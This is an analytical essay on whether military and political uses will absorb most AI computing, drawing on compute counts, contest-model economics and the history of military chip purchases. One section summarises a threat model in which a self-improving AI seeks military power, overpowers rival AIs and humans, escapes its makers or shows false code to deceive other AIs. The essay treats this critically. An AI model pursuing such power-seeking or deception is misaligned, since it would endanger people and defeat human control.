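# How much AI computing serves military and political ends, and what that means for the goals AI is built to pursue

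## What the expectation says and how it could be measured

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. AI compute is the capacity of those chips. Companies own most of it and use it to build and run chatbots, coding assistants, search engines and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and political campaigns also use AI. Some people expect that defence, intelligence and political competition will eventually take up most AI compute, and that developers will shape AI systems to suit those purposes.

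The expectation has three versions. The boldest is that states already use most AI compute. The second is that they will within about ten years. The third is that they will in the long run, once AI does most of the work that people do now. Evidence against one version may not refute the others. For example, a good count of today's chips could refute the first version but would provide very little evidence about the third.

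### Who holds it

Nobody prominent appears to have defended the present-day claim in print. The investor Peter Thiel (2019) came closest in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, a New York Times article that presented AI as at its core a military technology. Thiel was complaining that Google had opened an AI laboratory in China while ending a contract with the US Department of Defense. He was writing about what AI is good for, and he gave no estimate of who was using the chips.

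Known spending figures count against the claim. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that AI made up roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget. That budget was then below $1 trillion, so AI spending was less than $10 billion. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, puts the big US cloud companies' spending on data centres and other infrastructure at more than $300 billion in 2025. The comparison is rough, since it leaves out other countries' militaries and any AI spending the Pentagon classifies as something else, but the gap is very wide.

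The ten-year claim resembles a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a well-known former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the US government would have some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028. In *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project*, he expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, and the West to "use every GPU we can find" (a GPU is the kind of chip that much AI runs on). His reason, given in *The Free World Must Prevail*, is that AI much smarter than people would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

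This comes close to a majority claim, but Aschenbrenner gives no figure for the state's share of compute. He also expects the military phase to be temporary, with companies turning to civilian uses once the danger has passed, as Boeing did when it drew on its bombers to build the 707 airliner. So a military majority might last only a few years. The predicted dates have not yet passed, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted the forecast.

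Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has described something narrower. He suspected that the United States and China would eventually keep a small number of extremely powerful computers on army bases, according to an interview Data Center Dynamics reported in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt envisions nation-state nuclear-powered supercomputers surrounded by machine guns*. He gave no date, and a handful of guarded machines could hold most of the world's AI compute or only a small part of it.

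*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies to Aschenbrenner that AI's military importance need not lead to state control. Bombers and submarines are secret, yet much of their supply chain is private and open. Armed forces could protect their military applications of AI in the same way, without controlling most of the supply or most of the demand. This reply looks right if the secret lies in the application, such as the targeting data or the war plans, and states could then get what they need from a small share of AI computing. But if a general model is itself the weapon, as Aschenbrenner believes, guarding the application does not help much once a rival has copied the model.

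*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, is the closest text to the long-run claim. They argue that an AI with goals on a world scale would have reason to overpower its rivals, and might never disarm once it had armed itself. Such an AI would "likely spend most available resources" on defensive and offensive infrastructure in space. But these resources would belong to the AI, with or without a state involved, and would include matter and energy as well as computing. They also hope that an AI would be rational enough to balance its military preparations against doing good for people. They describe the present as a race driven more by private companies than by governments.

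So hardly anyone has explicitly defended the majority claim. People have defended related claims about what AI is for, who will control it, or how an AI would spend its own resources, but readers have to infer a share of compute from those claims themselves.

### What AI compute is

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can roughly count them and governments can block their sale. It therefore makes sense to ask what share of computing power serves military and political ends, a question that would make little sense for algorithms.

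Developers use compute for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from data and feedback. Inference is running the finished model, often in many copies at once, to answer questions or carry out tasks. Denain and Wu point out that before the final training run that produces a named model, companies use compute on experiments, on generating artificial training data, and on models they never release. An army that paid only for the final run of a special version would therefore rely on much earlier work that others had funded.

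Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them would mislead. Analysts convert every chip into H100-equivalents, after a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI gives the method in *AI Chip Owners*:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means the number of 8-bit operations, a fast but imprecise kind of arithmetic, that a chip can theoretically perform each second. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion, so a million of them count as roughly 656,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

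The unit has limits that matter for military use. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, considers it most directly relevant to training, though still a strong proxy for inference. It measures capacity, not work done, so chips that an army keeps idle for a crisis count as much as chips that run all day. Epoch AI's definition of AI compute also covers only chips in data centres, which excludes the processors inside drones and missiles. Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised military AI needs little compute. An army could therefore use AI widely in battle while the state's share of compute stayed low.

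### Owning, renting and using

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Its category for China covers companies based there and does not imply government ownership.

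Counting compute by user instead of owner is also difficult, because it can be unclear which company is the user. Amazon, for instance, sells access to Anthropic's models on Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows the companies' accounts. It assigns these chips to Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them and books the revenue. For the period before 2026, it leaves the chips on which Microsoft sold OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's total, because OpenAI did not pay for them. How such chips are assigned can change an estimate by 10 to 25%.

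If a Pentagon office sent questions to an Anthropic model through Amazon, the computing would be counted as Amazon's in a tally by owner and as Anthropic's in a tally by user. The office would appear in neither. Much of the government project Aschenbrenner foresees would be missed in the same way, because the government's relationship with the laboratories might resemble the one it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the project could take over the industry's chips without any of them changing owner.

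The useful measure is therefore the state share, which is the fraction of AI compute (or of yearly spending on it) that serves military, intelligence or political uses, whoever owns the chips.

### Which uses count

Military use is any use by armed forces or their suppliers, including for weapons, targeting, planning, logistics, cyber operations and administration. Intelligence use is the gathering and analysis of information by spy agencies. Political use is use to gain, keep or contest power, including surveillance of a population, censorship, propaganda and campaigning. The term "state share" is a little loose because it includes an opposition party's campaign, though it leaves out a tax office's chatbot and chips that a government buys for university scientists.

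Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning that the same chip, model or data centre serves civilian and military purposes. Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant* quotes Thiel conceding that this is true of AI. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank IAPS, compares compute with oil, which is valuable to both an economy and an army. Bego calls dual-use a somewhat ill-defined term and treats it as a spectrum. Commercial cloud services that also host military systems are at the civilian end, and AI targeting for drones and missiles is at the military end. In between are commercial language models that armed forces adapt for intelligence analysis, command and targeting.

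When an army clerk asks a commercial chatbot to tidy up a supply report, the compute used to answer counts as military, since military use includes administration. It is harder to decide how much of the compute used to train the model should count too. Suppose the developer used 60 units of compute to build the model and 40 to run it, and armed forces account for 1% of the running. The military share is 0.4% if only the answers count, and 1% if a proportional part of the training is added. If the developer built the model chiefly to win the army's contract, one could assign all of the training to the army, which gives just over 60%.

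When a spy agency rents part of a commercial cloud, its measured share of computing depends on the period measured. If it uses ten thousand chips for one month and other customers use them for the other eleven, the agency has used a twelfth of their yearly capacity, but a count on a single day would attribute either all of the chips to it or none. If the contract is secret, outsiders can tell only that the cloud company's chips are in use.

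The total depends most on how we count the recommender systems that pick what each social network user sees. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and outside estimates from the middle of that year suggest that about half of its AI chips were working on recommendations. Meta's recommender systems would then use roughly 5% of the world's AI compute. Because its feeds carry campaign messages, counting the whole system as political would add several percentage points to the state share. Counting only the compute used to place those messages would add a small fraction of that.

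The most defensible rule is to count the compute that a military or political task itself uses, plus a proportional share of training compute where the data allow it, and to report a range. Any single figure for the state share depends on a choice about what to count, and readers can't see that choice from the figure alone.

### Share and influence

How much compute states use is a separate question from how far they decide what AI is built to do. Their influence covers both what developers train their models to do and what developers' usage policies allow customers to do.

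A government's influence on AI development can be much larger or smaller than its use of AI computing would suggest. A government that uses hardly any chips can still forbid their export, subsidise some laboratories and not others, or order a developer to withhold a model. Sastry and colleagues describe power over the allocation of compute as the ability to influence which AI systems people build, when, and who builds them, and a government can exercise that power over chips it will never use. Conversely, an army could run enormous numbers of ordinary commercial models without affecting how developers train them.

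Still, a customer's share of compute and its influence over AI are related. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) argues that computing infrastructure affects who can build AI and what kind they build. The institute is concerned with dominant companies, but the same reasoning applies to any customer large enough to bargain. A state that bought half of all compute would surely influence the product. But a small share is not reliable evidence that a state has little influence.

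Different evidence bears on each question. For the share, economic theory can show the conditions under which rivals would put most of their resources into a contest, but not whether those conditions hold. The history of computing since the 1940s offers a precedent in which military demand came first and civilian demand followed. Counts of chips and budgets give the closest estimate of the present share, but secrecy and rented capacity make them less reliable. Projections extend those counts forward and are only as good as the growth rates they assume.

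Influence can also be studied through other evidence. Military systems in use and tools for surveillance and campaigning show which tasks states want done, but rarely how much compute those tasks take. Contracts and contract disputes show what armed forces ask developers to change and what developers refuse. Experiments can test, at least in the laboratory, whether a model trained or instructed to pursue military aims behaves differently in other settings. The record of export controls, subsidies and restrictions on releases shows how governments can affect AI that runs on chips they don't own.

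## Why rivalry might absorb most computing, and why it might not

Economic theory gives some reason to take seriously the claim that rivalry could absorb most computing. In certain simple models, rivals who can take each other's output spend half or more of their resources on fighting, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. If computing becomes the main resource of rich countries, the same models predict that most of it will go to conflict. But this prediction depends far more on how much rivals can take from each other than on the models' other assumptions.

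### A contest over everything

Most of economics is about people who produce things and trade them. In contest models, people can also make a living by taking what others have produced, and they can spend resources on defending their own output. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first such model, in 1954. Hardly anyone followed it up until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman revived the subject decades later.

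Every contest model needs a rule that turns spending on fighting into winnings. The most common rule comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on rent-seeking, which is spending to capture wealth instead of creating it. If rival i spends F_i on fighting, then:

share of rival i = F_i^m ÷ (F_1^m + F_2^m + … + F_n^m)

The share can be a fraction of the prize or a probability of winning all of it. Rivals who don't mind risk will spend the same amount either way. The exponent m, the decisiveness of fighting, is how strongly a spending advantage increases a side's share. A side that outspends its only rival two to one gets a 59% share if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 80% if m is 2. Chance plays a smaller part in who wins when m is high.

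In a contest among n identical rivals, each has resources R, spends F on fighting, and turns the remaining R − F into an equal amount of output. All the output goes into a common pool, which the rivals divide by Tullock's rule.

Suppose one rival considers moving a unit of resources from production to fighting. If everyone currently spends F, its share is 1/n, and the extra unit raises that share by m(n − 1) ÷ (n²F). The pool contains n(R − F), so the rival gains m(n − 1)(R − F) ÷ (nF). The cost is one unit of lost output, but the rival would only have received 1/n of that unit. In equilibrium, where no rival can do better by changing its own spending, the gain equals the cost:

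m(n − 1)(R − F) ÷ (nF) = 1/n

Multiplying both sides by nF gives m(n − 1)(R − F) = F, and therefore:

F/R = m(n − 1) ÷ [1 + m(n − 1)]

When m = 1, two rivals each spend half of their resources on fighting, and five rivals each spend four fifths. For two rivals, the formula becomes m/(m + 1), the result Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive. So much is wasted because each of five rivals gets only a fifth of whatever it adds to the pool, so it loses little by producing less.

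The final formula does not contain R, so a world ten times richer spends ten times as much on fighting but the same fraction of its resources. This weakens a popular reply to the majority claim, namely that civilian demand for AI is growing so fast that it will far exceed military demand. Growth also increases what there is to fight over, so it lowers the military fraction only if the new output is harder to take than the old.

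When rivals are unequal, the poorer one can spend a larger share of its resources on fighting, a pattern Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. If m is 1 and one country has 140 units of resources while the other has 60, each spends 50 on fighting. That is 36% of the richer country's resources and 83% of the poorer one's, though together they still spend half of their combined total. A country with fewer chips might therefore commit a much larger share of them to its armed forces.

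Nobody knows the right value of m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of these rules, so the numbers above illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

### When only part of the output is up for grabs

In this model, nobody owns anything until the fighting is over. That describes the modern world poorly, because most of what a country produces is in little danger of being seized by another. Suppose instead that a fraction k of each rival's output is contestable and each rival keeps the rest. The following calculation is new and unpublished, but it uses the same reasoning.

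An extra unit of fighting now gains only k times as much as before. It also costs more, because the rival gives up the whole of the secure part of a unit of output, 1 − k, as well as its share of the contestable part, k/n. Setting gain equal to cost:

km(n − 1)(R − F) ÷ (nF) = (1 − k) + k/n

and solving for F/R:

F/R = km(n − 1) ÷ [n + k(n − 1)(m − 1)]

If k is 1, this becomes the earlier formula. For two rivals with m = 1, it is k/2. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) get the same result in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* with a slightly different model. Two sides have a total income Y, of which a share σ is secure. Each spends (1 − σ)Y/4 on arms, so together they spend half of the insecure income.

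World military spending was about 2.3% of world output in 2023, according to figures Skaperdas and Vaidya cite. In the two-rival model with m = 1, spending 2.5% of output on fighting corresponds to a k of 5%. So states could be as selfish as the model assumes and still spend very little on fighting, because there is little to win.

Fraction of resources that two equal rivals spend on fighting:

| Decisiveness (m) | All output contestable | Half contestable | 5% contestable |
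|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 14% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 4.9% |

There is also a ceiling that holds however decisive fighting becomes. A rival that spent nothing on fighting would still keep its secure output, (1 − k)R, so in equilibrium no rival ends up with less than that. Every unit spent on fighting is a unit that nobody gets to consume. It follows that the rivals' average spending can't exceed kR. If 5% of output is contestable, fighting can't absorb more than 5% of resources. (For very high values of m the formula above breaks this limit and stops applying, because some rival would rather give up than match the others.)

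Fighting can therefore take most resources only if more than half of all output is contestable. With m = 1 the requirement is stricter. Two rivals never spend more than half, three do so only if k is above 75%, and five only if k is above 62.5%.

The figure of 5%, however, assumes that force alone decides who gets the contestable part. Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider rivals who settle without a fight, dividing the contested income partly by relative force and partly into equal halves. If β is the weight they give to force, spending on arms falls to β times what it would be if force alone decided. We can infer only the product of k and β from military budgets, so a burden of 2.5% fits both a k of 5% with β at 1 and a k of 50% with β at 0.1.

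These two worlds have the same budgets today but very different prospects. In the first, spending is low because little is worth fighting over. In the second, a great deal is worth fighting over and only habit and international norms keep spending down, so it could rise to 25% of resources if the norms collapsed. Skaperdas and Vaidya think international law and norms have been weakening for decades, and they expect more arming as a result. Their evidence concerns the direction of change and doesn't establish how large k is.

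We can get some idea from history of what happens when property is much less secure. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that until about two centuries ago, most of the large things societies built were for taking and defending property, such as city walls, castles, moats and siege engines. But they cite estimates that pre-modern states typically spent less than 5% of output on all their activities, and very rarely more than 10%. State budgets leave out what lords spent on their own castles and soldiers, so the true burden was higher, but it would have to have been several times higher to reach half of output.

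### Fear, bargains and deterrence

The rivals in a contest model arm because they want each other's output, but states may also arm because they are afraid. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, describes how a state that makes itself more secure tends to make others less secure, even if it has no wish to attack them. The others arm in response, and all of them may end up no safer than before. The problem eases when defence is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition seems hard to meet with AI. A fortress is easy to recognise, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used to plan food deliveries or cyberattacks.

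A well-known argument in political science holds that rivalry need not lead to war, because both sides lose something by fighting and know this beforehand. Say two equally strong states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that an explanation of war must therefore show why states fail to find such a bargain. He finds two answers convincing. Leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it, or they can't trust each other to keep the bargain, particularly when one side expects to be stronger later. He finds a third answer, that some disputed things can't be divided, logically possible but less persuasive.

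An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) traces this approach to Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining: legal liability, perfect information and no transaction costs. Countries competing over AI satisfy none of these conditions well. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* makes a similar point about a possible conflict between humans and AI systems that match them in power. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. Capabilities can also jump suddenly, so a bargain that is fair this year may look foolish the next. Both problems would also arise between two states.

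Even if Fearon is right that rivals nearly always reach a bargain, the majority claim could still be true, because his argument is about fighting and the claim doesn't require a war. What each side can demand in a bargain depends on what it would get in a war, so arms are useful even in peacetime. Fearon himself accepts that the lack of a world government may well foster arms races.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that how heavily rivals arm depends on how they bargain. If they divide the output according to each side's chance of winning a war, they arm exactly as heavily as if they expected to fight. If they split the savings from avoiding war equally, each spends φm ÷ (φm + 1) of its resources on arms, where φ is the fraction of output that would survive a war. With m = 1, each spends a third of its resources on arms if half of output would survive and 9% if a tenth would, compared with half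 under the first rule. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, also find that rivals who bargain to avoid a fight spend heavily on arms.

Deterrence is a better reply to the majority claim. Under Tullock's rule, more force always brings more winnings, but a state that only wants to avoid attack needs only enough force to make attacking it a bad idea. Once it can do unbearable damage to any attacker, further weapons add little. The force it needs may not grow with its economy, so the military fraction can fall as the country gets richer. In the model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then keep the peace with few arms.

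But how much is enough depends on what the rival does. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to limit their arms, but only to the point where attacking would become tempting. Paying for deterrence also makes peace less attractive, because a state at peace must keep paying. Fearon explains that this creates a feedback loop in which one side's arming gives the other a reason to arm more.

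The same burden can become a reason for war. In a two-period version of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the winner of a war no longer has a rival and can stop arming. If m is 1 and both sides care about the future as much as the present, they prefer war to a settlement whenever war would destroy less than 20% of what they are disputing. Nuclear war would destroy far more than that, but a cyberattack that disabled a rival's forces and left its factories standing might not.

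### Lobbying, lawsuits and elections

Skaperdas and Vaidya apply the same models to conflicts fought by persuasion instead of violence, such as two companies lobbying over a regulation or two parties campaigning for the same office. The prize is usually a fixed amount that doesn't shrink as the contestants spend. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, two equal sides together spend a fraction m/2 of the prize. If a regulation is worth $10 billion to whichever side wins and m is 1, they spend $5 billion in total. The value of the prize limits the spending, much as k does in the military case.

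In a contest of persuasion, the audience also matters. Skaperdas and Vaidya's formula includes one term for how much easier it is to argue for the truth and another for what the judge or voter already believes, and either can give one side an advantage. If equal spending would give one side a 90% chance of winning, and m is 1, each side's best choice is to spend 9% of the prize, compared with 25% in an even contest. So we should expect political spending to be concentrated where the outcome is in doubt.

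Cheaper persuasion doesn't change these sums. If AI cuts the cost of a campaign message to a tenth, then in the model, campaigns send ten times as many messages for the same money. Campaigns might use more computing by moving money from television advertisements and paid staff to AI, but their total budget would still depend on what winning is worth.

A democratic politician who loses an election usually keeps their house and their freedom, but an autocrat who loses power may lose everything. Rivals could therefore take almost everything an autocrat has, even if the country faces no foreign threat. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that the wealth of autocratic rulers attracts constant challenges from inside and outside the country. Such a ruler might spend far more on surveillance than the country's security would justify.

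Gerry Antioch of the Australian Treasury, cited by Skaperdas and Vaidya, estimated that persuasive activities made up as much as 30% of US output in 2012. Laband and Sophocleus estimated that spending on transfers of wealth, and on preventing them, equaled about a quarter of US output in 1985. Both categories are very broad. Persuasion here includes advertising and ordinary marketing, and few advertisements are attempts to gain political power.

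These figures suggest that rivalry could absorb most computing even if the state share is small. The majority claim would then be wrong, but the intuition behind it would be right. Companies compete for customers much as states compete for territory, and one firm's gain is often another's loss. They may well use a large part of the world's AI compute to compete, through targeted advertising or by training models mainly to keep up with each other.

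### Must a self-improving AI become a military one?

Turchin and Denkenberger also foresee a military future, but they reason from the goals of an AI instead of the interests of states. They build on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that AIs with very different final goals would adopt many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. They add military power to the list for any AI whose goals are worldwide or have no limit in time. Such an AI might have to deal with its makers, governments, other teams building AI, and the AIs those teams produce. Even if it defeats them all, it may still guard against rivals that haven't appeared yet.

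In their view, even a benevolent AI must pursue military goals, because to help everyone it must first be able to reach everyone and stop whoever would interfere. An AI with modest or mixed motives must also adopt military goals for a while, as civilians put on uniforms in wartime, or lose to an AI that does. They use "militarisation" to cover weapons and any other means of killing an opponent or changing its will without negotiation, along with the strategy for using them.

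They also expect this tendency to merge with national defence. An AI that turns against its makers has the difficult task of escaping and improving itself at the same time, whereas one whose owners help it can grow faster and has fewer enemies. They argue that armed forces are the owners most likely to help an AI gain power over the outside world. So the AI that gets ahead will probably be a military one.

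How much computing an AI devotes to conflict depends on how many rivals it has. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that succeed at random times within one year, so that the second AI appears about eight hours after the first. They admit that most AI teams are not trying to build a general intelligence. If AI improves itself extremely fast, eight hours might be enough for the first one to defeat all its rivals. If progress is slower, several AIs might develop at the same time, form two blocs and enter a long cold war.

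Their argument fits the contest model well. An AI with unlimited goals wants everything, so k is 1, and two rival AIs would each spend m/(m + 1) of their resources on fighting, which is more than half if m is above 1. If one AI wins, n is 1 and the formula gives zero, though the winner might keep arming if it fears future rivals.

The argument that rivalry will absorb most computing depends on a weak assumption about AIs' goals. An AI built to run a factory or answer questions, and content to do so within limits, has no reason to overpower the world. The argument also assumes that an AI that needs military power would spend most of its resources on it, but such an AI could want only enough force to be safe and use the rest for whatever it values.

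Two AIs might also be better than two governments at keeping bargains. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a proposal that AIs show each other their source code to prove they will cooperate, and suggest that AIs with compatible goals could merge. That would remove much of the mistrust that Fearon considers a main cause of war. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that sharing code would work reliably, since an AI could show false code. If somebody solved that problem, the case that military uses will permanently take up most computing would be much weaker.

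### What AI might do to the contest

The decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects from AI corresponds to a higher m in the model. The table shows that this would increase spending on fighting, but never beyond k. When 5% of output is contestable, doubling m from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the burden to 4.9%, just below the 5% ceiling.

A very high m would also make the contest unlikely to last. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, finds that rivals can coexist without a ruler only if m is low enough and everyone's income is high enough to survive on. Otherwise the system breaks down, possibly into a hierarchy. If a small lead in AI brought total victory, there might be a few years of enormous military spending and then a single dominant power with no rivals left. This supports the ten-year version of the majority claim much more than the long-run version.

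AI could also make m smaller. If defenders used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software faster than attackers could exploit them, a large advantage in computing might bring little gain.

The effect on k seems more important, and k could rise or fall. Much of a rich country's output now comes from skilled people, such as programmers, who are hard to capture and harder to put to work. If AI did most of the work, output would come from chips and power plants, which a conqueror might be able to run without anyone's cooperation. Models are even easier to take because a thief only needs to copy them, although the victim would still have the original.

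Research on natural resources gives this worry some support. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a study of Colombia in which Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that a 137% rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2005 led to an additional 14% increase in paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality. Oil is valuable, takes few workers to produce, and is easy to seize. Skaperdas and Vaidya also cite a theoretical paper by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, in which growth in industries that use a lot of equipment and few workers can increase theft and conflict because honest work becomes less rewarding by comparison. That result assumes that fighting needs many people, which may not remain true if armies automate.

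Seizing data centres might gain a conqueror little, which is a reason to expect rivalry to absorb less computing. Data centres are fragile, and the defender could destroy the chips before losing them. They also need replacement parts from a supply chain that spans many countries, so a conqueror who broke the chain would be left with ageing equipment. Nobody has a good estimate of how these effects balance against the reasons to expect rivalry to absorb more.

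### From a share of resources to a share of computing

The models so far describe a share of all resources, but the majority claim is about computing. The two shares can differ if armed forces use computing more heavily than civilians do. Suppose states spend 2.5% of output on fighting and the other 97.5% goes to civilian uses. For most AI compute to be military, each military dollar would have to buy more than 39 times as much AI compute as each civilian dollar. If civilians spent 1% of their resources on AI computing, armed forces would have to spend more than 39% of theirs. Paul Scharre's estimate for the Pentagon in 2025 was roughly 1%.

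A gap like that could open for a few years if a government ran a crash programme and bought up chips while civilian users went without. The ten-year version of the claim could therefore be true even if most output isn't contestable, but it requires a government that believes a lead in AI will be decisive, and a budget and chip supply that can grow very quickly.

Such a gap would be hard to sustain in the long run. Once AI does most civilian work too, computing will be a large part of everyone's spending, and armed forces could not be 39 times as computing-intensive as civilians. If half of civilian spending went to computing, armed forces could be at most twice as intensive, and their share of computing would be close to their share of all spending. The long-run claim then holds only if more than half of the world's output is contestable, at least two rivals neither defeat each other nor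 merge, and no bargain or form of deterrence lets them make do with less.

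## The military share of computing since the 1940s

The claim that most computing serves military and political ends was roughly true of American computing for about fifteen years after the Second World War. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US public support for computing, estimates that the government contributed about three quarters of the total in those years, mainly because of the Cold War. The figure appears to describe research and development money, on which the government spent three times as much as industry in 1950. Nobody recorded how much of the machines' working time went to military jobs and how much to civilian ones. But in 1961 an army laboratory could still list every modern computer in the country, and a large proportion of them did government work.

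Governments now buy about 1% of the world's chips. So the military share of computing has fallen a long way over the past 65 years, whereas the majority claim implies that it will rise for AI.

### Codebreakers and bombers

The US Army and Navy used punched-card machines for codebreaking from about 1935, and during the Second World War they ordered specialised electronic machines from companies such as National Cash Register and Eastman Kodak. Snyder (1977) reports in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* that several companies refused further orders after the war because the work was secret and too narrow to promise much profit. Naval officers therefore founded their own company, Engineering Research Associates, and the Navy gave it work under a standing contract.

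In 1946 the Navy sent James Pendergrass to a series of lectures on general-purpose computers. He saw that one programmable machine could replace many specialised ones. Some of those had become useless before they were finished because the problem they were meant to solve had gone away. The company delivered the resulting computer, Atlas, in December 1950. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which later took over the codebreaking work, puts its cost at nearly $1 million.

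The Army paid for ENIAC, America's first electronic digital computer, to calculate the paths of shells. Its first job, in late 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began another early computer, Whirlwind, in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. The project's leader, Jay Forrester, turned it into a general-purpose machine fast enough to respond to events as they happened, which raised the cost. By 1949 the project took nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics, and the Navy planned to cut its yearly funding from $1.15 million to $250,000. The Air Force rescued the project because it needed such a computer to track Soviet bombers.

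The air-defence network that followed, SAGE, connected radars to 23 control centres. It cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion and was out of date when the Air Force finished it in 1963, because missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. IBM earned over $500 million from the 56 computers it built for SAGE, about a twentieth of the total cost. This was still a very large contract for IBM. According to the historian Douglas Noble, the US Air Force provided over half of the company's revenue from electronic data processing in the 1950s.

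### Who bought the chips

The best yearly record concerns the integrated circuit, a single piece of semiconductor that holds many transistors and the connections between them. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, reprints figures that John Tilton published in 1971 for shipments by US manufacturers:

| Year | All shipments ($ million) | To the US government ($ million) | To everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
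|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Tilton estimated the government's purchases for the first three years. They include purchases by the space agency NASA, which used the circuits in the guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft, so the armed forces' share was lower. The table's figures are also in dollars, and the government tended to pay more. In the middle and late 1950s, the military paid about twice as much for the average semiconductor device as private buyers did. If the same had been true of integrated circuits in 1968, the government would have received less than a quarter of them.

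The famous 100% for 1962 describes a tiny market in a product that almost nobody else wanted. For semiconductors of all kinds, the government's share was 38% in 1955, peaked at 48% in 1960, and fell to 25% in 1968 and 6% in 1973. It was back at 12% by 1977. (The figures from 1969 onwards come from a different survey, which may explain part of the fall.)

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) attributes 1.0% of the $630.5 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2024 to governments, including their armed forces. Their share was also 1% in 2018, according to I-Connect007's *Semiconductor Demand Drivers Increase Across the Board in 2018* (2019). It probably fell to about 0.9% in 2025, when government-related demand grew by 15% while sales for computers, including AI data centres, grew by more than 60%, according to *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion*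 (2026) by WSTS, which collects these statistics. IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026) gives a forecast of $1.5 trillion for worldwide sales in 2026. At that level, governments would have to spend almost 90% more on chips than in 2025 to keep their share.

These statistics seem to sort chips by the kind of equipment they go into. If an intelligence agency rents a server in a commercial data centre, its chips probably count under computers. The 1% is therefore a better guide to weapons and specialised equipment than to how much AI computing states use.

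### How civilian demand overtook the state's

Private laboratories invented both the transistor and the integrated circuit, and the government's main contribution was to buy them early. IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, yet it left integrated circuits out of its new System/360 computers. It did not ship a computer that used them until 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. NASA and the Air Force took the risk, and were willing to pay a great deal, because guidance computers for spacecraft and Minuteman II missiles had to be small, light and very reliable.

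Their orders gave manufacturers practice, which reduced costs. Slomovic reports that the price of one type of memory chip in the 1970s fell to 68% of its previous level each time the total number ever produced doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would bring the price down to about 2% of its starting level. The government also liked to have a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between companies.

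Early orders also attracted private money. Noyce wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million from the government had grown into about $100 million of research and development spending, much of it by companies. He co-invented the integrated circuit and ran the semiconductor division at Fairchild, a leading manufacturer, so he knew the business well but also had an interest in keeping military customers happy.

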